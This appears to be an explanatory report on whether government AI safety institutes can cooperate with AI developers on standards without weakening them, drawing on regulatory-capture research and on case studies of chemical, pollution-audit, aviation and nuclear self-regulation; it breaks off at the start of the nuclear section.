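# Can government AI safety institutes agree standards with industry without weakening them?

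## What are AI safety institutes, and what would it mean to weaken a standard?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and contributes to standards for the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, the European Union and others have since set up bodies that do similar work. Most of these bodies are not regulators. They usually test a company's models with the company's consent, and they help write standards that the company can choose to follow. People disagree about how this closeness affects the standards. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, which should make the standards better informed, but they also control access to the models, which gives the institutes a reason to keep them happy.

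### Why governments founded the institutes

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments settled on this focus at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Their joint declaration described the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. Because this definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category once newer ones overtake it, even though its abilities have not changed.

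The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives three reasons for a public testing body. Most evaluations of the best models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". Some tests, such as those for help with weapons, also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

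Cooperation with industry was part of the design from the start. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as Britain's contribution to a collaboration on safety testing that political leaders and frontier developers had agreed at Bletchley the same day.

The U.S. Department of Commerce put the American institute under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists facilitating standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models first among the institute's tasks, whereas the British institute's list began with testing and research.

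Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They said they aimed to build an international network and make their technical methods "interoperable", which in effect means that one institute should be able to understand and use another's tests. They also pledged to promote international standards, but the statement did not oblige any government to require anything of developers.

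### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. For a test of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, research means inventing the test and finding out what it actually measures. Standards work means writing the test up so that other people can repeat it, and describing good practice. Cooperation means persuading a company to open its model to the testers and a foreign institute to trust the result.

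Araujo and colleagues separated developing standards from setting them. Developing means identifying good practice and turning it into guidelines, while setting means turning guidelines into rules that people can act on and that authorities can often enforce. The early institutes did a good deal of developing but rather little setting.

The institutes had no regulatory powers, and Araujo and colleagues thought this had helped by keeping them small and technical and sparing them some political fights. Being part of government still gave them some leverage, because a company that refused access might expect a tougher response later. But Araujo and colleagues also reported the criticism that relations with industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. Both points are plausible, but neither is supported by a measurement.

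### From a test to a law

People use the word "standard" for anything from a benchmark to a statute, and these have very different force.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes testing as measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. It treats testing as one method of evaluation, which is the broader task of judging whether something meets a set of criteria. A test might show that a model completes 38% of the steps in a dangerous task, but whether 38% is too much is a separate decision.

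A guideline is advice about good practice that nobody has to follow. The American institute, for example, asked for public comment, through NIST, on a draft about evaluating "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

A technical standard is a document that experts agree on within a standards organisation, usually by consensus. The best-known international standards organisations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, noted that an international standard can contain requirements, worded with "shall", whereas a technical report contains none. Following these requirements is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory.

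A code of practice describes how companies can meet a duty. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models. The European Commission says it sets out how providers can demonstrate compliance, partly through external evaluations. A company can decline to follow the code but still has to comply with the AI Act, the law behind it. The Act makes the standard binding, meaning that a breach has a legal consequence.

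A test method can pass through several of these forms. Singapore offers an example that has gone part of the way:

1. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that works with Singapore's AI safety institute, built toolkits for testing AI applications.
2. Singapore then proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on them. It covers benchmarking, which means scoring systems on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal went before a meeting of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI in April 2026, where more than 35 national bodies were due to take part.
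3. If the subcommittee eventually agrees a standard, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC could adopt it. They have started doing this with a related document on measuring the accuracy of language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, which the German standards body DIN (2026) lists as a draft European standard.
4. The Commission could then cite the European version in the EU's Official Journal, which would make it a harmonised standard. A company that follows one gets a legal presumption that it complies with the matching parts of the AI Act, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains.

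After the last step, a company could still use another method, but it would have to show that the method was good enough. Most companies would presumably follow the standard because that is easier, so a technical committee's decision years earlier about how to run a test would in practice determine what the law requires.

The people who write a test lose control of it as it becomes a standard. NIST plans to hand its draft on AI testing to a committee led by the private sector, which represents the United States at ISO and IEC, and expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor". NIST also warns that such drafts will probably change once a standards organisation takes them up. The changes may improve the test, but they may equally make a demanding test easy, in a meeting that few outsiders follow.

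The European end of this route is not yet open for frontier models. According to the European Commission, the harmonised standards in preparation cover topics such as risk management and human oversight for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the standards bodies approved the first European standard to support the Act in June 2026, and that it covers how a company manages quality. For general-purpose models, the Commission chose to try the code of practice before starting on technical standards, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

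### Four bodies compared

The institutes are at different points along this route, and their place in government has changed. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, in October 2026. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up its old department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

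| Body | Parent body | Legal powers over developers | Role in standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI), United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; tests under voluntary agreements | Writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards |
| AISI, United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | None | Develops test methods; leaves formal standard-setting to others |
| Japan AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | Examines test methods and prepares guidance for business |
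| EU AI Office | European Commission, in its technology department | Can evaluate models, require changes and restrict a model's availability | Oversees the code of practice; the Commission requests harmonised standards |

The American row follows NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the institute's tasks. The best account for Japan, and for the British role in standards, is still the 2024 one by Araujo and colleagues. The AI Office's powers come from the AI Act and are listed in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Commission tender for outside technical help. The office is still hiring the staff to use them, and officials expected to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, subject to budget (European Commission,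 *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

### Harmonisation and weakening

Harmonisation means bringing companies or countries to a shared standard. It goes further than interoperability, since two institutes can run the same test and still disagree about what score is acceptable. It is also wider than the EU's "harmonised standard", which is a particular legal instrument. Japan harmonised in this wider sense when it aligned its AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

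Agreeing on one standard does not settle how strict it will be. Suppose one country requires twenty days of outside testing before release and another requires five. A common rule of ten days would weaken the first country's standard and strengthen the second's, and nobody could tell from the word "aligned" which effect is larger.

A standard becomes weaker if it covers fewer risks, requires a lower level of safety, requires less checking of whether developers meet it, requires less disclosure of what the checkers find, or imposes lighter consequences for failure. It helps to assess these five features separately.

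Much of this can happen without changing the main text. For example, a rule might read, "A developer shall test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, and shall not release a model that fails." The details would be in an annex that officials and companies periodically revise together.

In the original annex, "dangerous capabilities" means the abilities to help with biological weapons, to help with cyberattacks, and to escape human control. For biology, testers give untrained volunteers an exercise that stands in for work on a biological weapon. Some volunteers have only a search engine, and others have the model as well. The model fails if it raises the share of steps that volunteers complete by more than 10 percentage points. A public institute runs the test and publishes the result. It switches off the model's safeguards for the test because a determined attacker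 may get round them. If a developer releases a failing model, a regulator can fine the company and order it to withdraw the model.

Now a company submits a model. Volunteers with a search engine complete 20% of the steps, and those with the model complete 38%. The uplift is 18 points, so the model fails.

Two years later the rule reads the same, but its annex has changed. The annex no longer lists loss of human control, on the ground that nobody can measure it reliably, so the standard covers fewer risks. The required level is also lower. The permitted uplift has risen from 10 points to 25, so the same model, with the same 18 points, now passes. The checking has changed too. The developer now runs the test itself, with safeguards on, and measures an uplift of 6 points, which would have passed even under the old limit. The institute receives a confidential summary, so outsiders cannot see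 that the measured uplift has fallen from 18 points to 6. If a developer does release a failing model, the regulator may now only ask the company in writing for a plan.

Each revision might be reasonable. Some tests are unreliable, and publishing a dangerous result in detail can help people who want to cause harm. But even a justified revision leaves the standard weaker on the feature it changes.

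A rule can lose coverage without being revised. If "frontier model" means the most capable models of the day, a model covered today will eventually fall outside the rule, and a company could then release an equally dangerous new model without testing it.

A revision can strengthen some of the five features while weakening others, so they do not add up neatly to one score. Suppose the old rule had let developers test their own models against the 10-point limit, and a revision raised the limit to 15 but gave the testing to the institute. The new limit is less strict, but the model would have passed under the old rule with the developer's result of 6 points and would fail under the new one with the institute's result of 18.

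Whether a standard has been weakened also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with an earlier version is fairly easy. Comparing it with the standard officials would have written without the companies is much harder, because that document does not exist. For example, NIST staff decided against detailed technical requirements in their outline on AI testing because the field was changing too fast. A standard on those lines would set no particular level of safety that later negotiations could lower. A critic could fairly call it thin, but to show that cooperation with industry had weakened it, they would need evidence that a more demanding version was possible and that the companies had kept it out.

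## Why might cooperation with industry weaken a standard, and when might it strengthen one?

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions are steered toward the interests of the industry it oversees. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring both that companies influence policymakers and that the resulting policy harms the public interest. By this definition, a developer that persuades an institute to drop a test that gives random results has influenced the institute but not captured it. It is also not capture if officials write a bad test without talking to anyone, because no company influenced them.

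Most of the theory concerns regulators, which can fine a company or keep its rivals out of a market. Much of it still applies to the safety institutes, because they need the companies' consent to test and their work may end up in law.

### Why small groups get their way

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. An industry can ask the state for money, barriers against new competitors, help against rival products and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than money, because new entrants would take a share of any subsidy.

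Stigler thought voters allow this because following policy takes time and effort. He estimated that America's quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, or roughly $25 per American. That was too little to make most voters study oil policy, but the oil companies had strong reason to study it and to reward politicians who helped them.

Frontier AI fits this pattern fairly well. A test that delays a release by a month can cost one developer a lot. Everybody shares the benefit, a slightly lower chance of an accident, but people can't see the accidents a test prevents.

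Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where railways had less to fear from them, as he expected. But they also did so where the roads were better, which concern for the public would explain just as well. He then examined when states began to license 11 occupations, found that over half of his coefficients were not significant, and called the results "not robust". On the article's fiftieth anniversary, ProMarket, a publication of the Chicago research centre named after him, ran a reassessment that puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a 2013 book on preventing capture, describe capture as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". On this view, it makes more sense to ask how much influence an industry has, and by what route, than whether it has captured an agency.

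### Four routes of influence

Lobbying is the most visible way for industry to weaken a standard. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Evidence from banking suggests that lobbying works. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviewed the research and judged it consistent with regulatory capture and with weaker support for tighter rules. A company that dislikes an AI safety institute's test can also bypass the institute and lobby the minister who sets its budget and tasks.

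Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, provides one argument for putting a technical body between companies and politicians. In Tai's model, an agency's own policy preferences help it get better information from an outside party than a political leader could. For instance, a sceptical official might make a company work harder to prove its case. Tai suggests that governments may design agencies partly to limit the capture of elected politicians.

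Dependence on industry for information is harder to avoid. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economic literature, analyses the problem as a chain of three parties, such as a minister, an agency and a company. The minister relies on the agency to find out what the company knows. If the agency finds something damaging, the company has a reason to offer it something for staying silent. Instead of money, a company could offer a safety institute early access to its next model, which the institute needs to do its job.

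A company can also hand over too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, pointed out that American law puts no filter on the information that participants send to an agency. Some legal doctrines meant to keep decisions open even reward people for sending large amounts of complex material. According to Wagner, only well-informed insiders can then follow what the agency decides. An institute that received a million pages of test logs would have the same difficulty, even though the company could truthfully say it had disclosed everything.

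Cooperation might also weaken a standard in a third way, through staff moving between companies and government. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz use a formal model to explain why a company might reward a lenient official with a future job instead of a bribe. Everybody can see the job, so officials still in post learn from each hire that the company rewards leniency. Nobody has to make an explicit deal, so an anti-corruption investigator has little to find.

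*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of senior American regulators and found that those who had moved between the public and private sectors regulated more and enforced more strictly. Perhaps a reputation for strictness makes an official more valuable to a company that needs help with complicated rules. The finding does not concern AI, but it is a reason not to treat every former company employee at an institute as a sign of leniency. An institute that hired nobody with industry experience would also struggle to run its tests.

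A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical experts in congressional offices, some of them partly funded by companies, can make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. It can be difficult to tell whether this is capture or whether the experts used their experience to recognize a bad proposal.

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials consider. It leaves little trace because the proposals it excludes are never made, so nobody has to reject them. Companies can set the agenda by publishing their own approach first. Some experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation.

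Companies can also influence what officials measure. An institute can most easily write a standard for a risk that already has a test, and developers build many of the tests. A risk without a test may be left out of the standard, as loss of human control was in the invented annex described earlier. The former staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. This is awkward for the institutes, because governments founded them to work on technical detail.

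### What researchers have found in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of industry influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (which includes lobbying) in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

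Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. One of them said barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees also thought industry had not captured American AI policy at that point, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

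These counts reflect what informed people found important, but many experts can worry about a channel that never changes a rule. The table may have prompted some of the answers, and the developers might have answered differently. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies harm the public, which makes the second half of the definition of capture very hard to apply.

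In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles about large AI events for attempts at influence. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens to the techniques of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but it rarely shows what officials would have done otherwise.

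Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined who supplies American regulators with evidence. They collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others had sent to federal agencies in 40 proceedings about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared the types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

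Businesses supplied less evidence in these comments than others did, whereas one would expect them to supply more if they were using the comments to exploit an advantage in information. Civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, universities 2.4 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

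About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses did not differ reliably from other groups in how often they did so. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 54.8% of all the self-citations.

This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with references, but it does not settle much about the institutes. A developer's main advantage is what it knows about its own model, and it can share that in a meeting or a test report without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the evidence changed any decision, since many of the proceedings had not led to a rule. Some earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that holds for AI, businesses are getting more influence even though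 they cite fewer sources.

### The case for cooperation

Reiss (2014), a legal scholar, objects that the label "capture" presumes close ties are bad, which makes it harder to work out good policy. Close ties can improve an institute's tests, because a developer knows how it trained a model, what safeguards it added and how people use it. Without that knowledge, an institute may test for the wrong thing or fail to bring out an ability that the model has, and then publish a falsely reassuring result.

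A company that expects officials to use every disclosure against it will probably disclose as little as it can. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers will share commercially sensitive information only through a body they trust, and that they may fear an aggressive regulator would obtain it.

Rules written without enough knowledge also go out of date. Ball gives the example of rules that identified frontier models by a threshold based on the model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it. Developers then began to make "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because as ordinary models grow past it,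 a rule meant for a few very large companies starts to apply to small ones. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since companies change more slowly.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that early rules can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect established companies, and that agencies find their rules so slow to revise that they often stop trying. He would rely mainly on general laws about harm, fraud and contract, which do not depend on any particular technology. This approach works best where courts can order compensation for victims afterwards, and less well for a rare catastrophe, where the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

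Dickinson also cites capture as a reason for legislators to write few new rules, arguing that large technology companies will shape them. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that capture would leave the companies without serious rules. Both sides accept that industry has influence, but they disagree about how safe people would be if nobody wrote rules.

Compliance also takes money and time, even when a rule makes people safer. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The argument about money is weaker for frontier developers, because they are mostly large. But if a test delays a model by two months, doctors or engineers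 who would have used it also lose two months, however rich the developer is.

Ball doubts that a government regulator could keep up, because agencies adopt new technology slowly and legislatures sometimes underfund work that both parties support. He also expects other powerful groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, to press a central regulator for rules that protect their jobs. But he accepts that the British and American institutes have hired able people, and that officials find it hard not to defer to a company's experts. He proposes competing private bodies that government would authorise and developers could choose to join.

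In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered another way to get the benefits of cooperation, which they pictured as a pyramid of enforcement. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally revoking its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company complies. Most cases should end cheaply at the bottom, because companies know they could lose their licences.

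Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that industry might capture a regulator that was on friendly terms with it. They therefore wanted a public interest group to take part in the negotiations, with the same information as the regulator and the same right to go to court.

Safety institutes without legal powers can use only the bottom of this pyramid, unless companies believe that a legislature will add the higher levels. Adding an outside group looks more promising. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that such groups can contribute a lot of documented evidence. But it would be difficult to include them in secret tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which are among the most important tests.

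### How strict a scheme will a company accept?

A small model makes the role of the legal threat clearer. Its numbers are an illustration, not estimates.

Suppose an institute offers a company a voluntary scheme of strictness s. Each unit of strictness costs the company c, and joining brings it a benefit B, such as a better reputation or free expert testing. If the company refuses, there is a probability p that its refusal leads to a law, which would cost it L.

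Joining is worth B − cs to the company. Refusing is worth −pL, the expected cost of the law. So the company joins if

cs ≤ B + pL.

With c = 1, B = 4 and L = 20, the company accepts a strictness of up to 4 if there is no chance of a law. The limit rises to 4 + 2 = 6 at p = 0.1 and to 4 + 10 = 14 at p = 0.5.

Lobbying can therefore weaken a voluntary standard without changing its text. If companies convince a legislature to drop the issue, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the strictest scheme this company will accept falls from 14 to 6. Cooperation can raise that limit by lowering c. If the developer's engineers show the institute how to run an equally demanding test at half the cost, c falls to 0.5, and the limit at p = 0.1 rises from 6 to 12.

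A common standard is harder, because companies differ. Take three companies with the same B and L as before but different costs:

| Company | Cost per unit of strictness | Limit at p = 0.1 | Limit at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 9 | 21 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 7 |

At p = 0.1, a voluntary standard that all three companies accept cannot exceed 3, although company A would accept 9. The institute could set the standard at 6 and lose company C, but C's model may be the one that most needs testing. With a stronger threat of law, at p = 0.5, the institute could get all three to accept 7.

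The model treats strictness as a single number, whereas a standard can become stricter on one feature and weaker on another. It assumes that a company that joins also complies. In the model, each company also decides alone, but in practice a company may accept a strict standard if its rivals have to meet it too.

The most important omission is that the institute may not know how strict the standard should be. Suppose a strictness of 5 would prevent serious harm, and the institute is negotiating with one company that would accept at most 6. A well-informed institute would ask for 5 and get it without any law. But if the company has convinced the institute that 3 is enough, the institute will ask for 3, the company will agree, and both may sincerely consider the negotiation a success.

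The institute could also err the other way and ask for 12. The company would then refuse, and the institute would test nothing. If the threat of law were strong enough to raise the company's limit to 14, the company would accept 12 and have to meet seven units of strictness that protect nobody. A credible threat helps an institute get the standard it asks for but does not help it choose that standard. For that, the institute needs knowledge that the companies largely hold and a way to check what they tell it.

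## What happened when other industries helped write or check their own safety rules?

Chemical makers, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators also know more about their own plants and products than officials do. Governments and trade associations have tried several ways to use that knowledge while still checking it. The four cases below differ in who wrote the rules, who checked them and who paid.

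| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Who paid the checkers | What happened to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, from 1989 | The trade association | Each company checked itself | The company | Offers of help, but no expulsions in the period studied |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, from 1996 | Government | Private auditors | The audited plant | Anything from a letter to loss of electricity |
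| Boeing 737 MAX, approved in 2017 | The US aviation regulator | Boeing employees acting for the regulator, and the regulator's own engineers | Boeing and the government | The aircraft complied; regulators grounded it after the second crash |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, US, from 1979 | The operators' institute, on top of the regulator's binding rules | The institute | The operators | Pressure from other operators and, twice, a report to the regulator |

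### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

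The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices for companies to follow but set no results for them to reach. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a result signed by the chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

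King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions reports that American law requires from factories handling toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

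Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. But after the programme began, the yearly improvement of non-members sped up by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members.

The finding that members did worse is fairly fragile. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not detectably reduce members' toxic emissions. King and Lenox did not measure accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also covered.

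Responsible Care was strong on only one of the five features of a standard, the range of risks it covered. It required no particular level of safety, no outside checking and no publication of each company's assessment, and in practice it imposed no penalty. A scheme like this can do harm if it makes careless companies look like careful ones, because customers and campaigners then find it harder to put pressure on the careless ones. King and Lenox could tell them apart only because a separate law had made factories report their emissions.

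The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002, an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that a new management system had replaced the codes and that members now had a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes rely on impartial compliance checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

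### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

Outside checking can be unreliable if the company chooses the checker. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

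Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
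2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare both systems with independent readings.

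Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Nearly three quarters of all their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of independent readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. This showed that the auditors had made up passing numbers, and ruled out the possibilities that plants were aiming to comply as cheaply as possible or that the industry had captured the regulator and obtained a limit it could just meet.

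Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings shrinks that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished plants that were slightly over a limit, so they had little to fear from an honest auditor. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than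 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

So the checking failed in Gujarat, and fixing it helped most where violations already had serious consequences. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses mattered. They roughly estimated the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but warned that auditors and the engineers checking them might eventually collude.

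Gujarat approved random assignment of auditors, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of public programmes. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment. The rules leave how much auditors are paid, and how they receive the money, to later guidelines, so a plant could still end up paying its auditor directly.

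Credit rating has a similar conflict of interest. Under the issuer-pays model, a company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to be paid up front, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a bad rating. But the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

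### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on its behalf. The case for this resembles the case for cooperation in AI, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency is short of engineers. The arrangement also seemed to work, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which oversees the FAA, described the agency's safety record as historically excellent.

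In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down. MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157.

The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, and its engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and oversee Boeing. The arrangement for delegating FAA work to Boeing employees also did not make them independent enough of the company.

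The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture. It argued that the rules needed repair if a model of aircraft that complied with them could crash twice in five months. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

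The House report also accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Regulatory capture may therefore not be the whole explanation, since even a strict regulator can approve a dangerous design if the company leaves something out. A tougher FAA might have asked better questions, but only if its engineers had enough time and knowledge to ask them.

Checking and disclosure failed most clearly. Coverage was also weak, because the rules did not deal properly with new software in an old aircraft. The consequences were severe but came after the deaths. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports a 20-month grounding, and Levin's *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020) reports that Boeing lost billions of dollars. The prospect of such losses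 did not prevent the accidents, perhaps because Boeing's managers did not believe the aircraft would crash.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft.

These investigations explain one disaster, so they can't show how often delegation fails. The FAA had delegated work for years without a comparable disaster, and nobody knows whether government engineers working alone would have caught the fault. The case does show that when accidents are rare, a weak check can go unnoticed for a long time because the safety record still looks good.

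### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. INPO sets standards for running a plant well and sends teams to inspect its members, whose fees fund the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, separately enforces binding rules and can shut a plant down.

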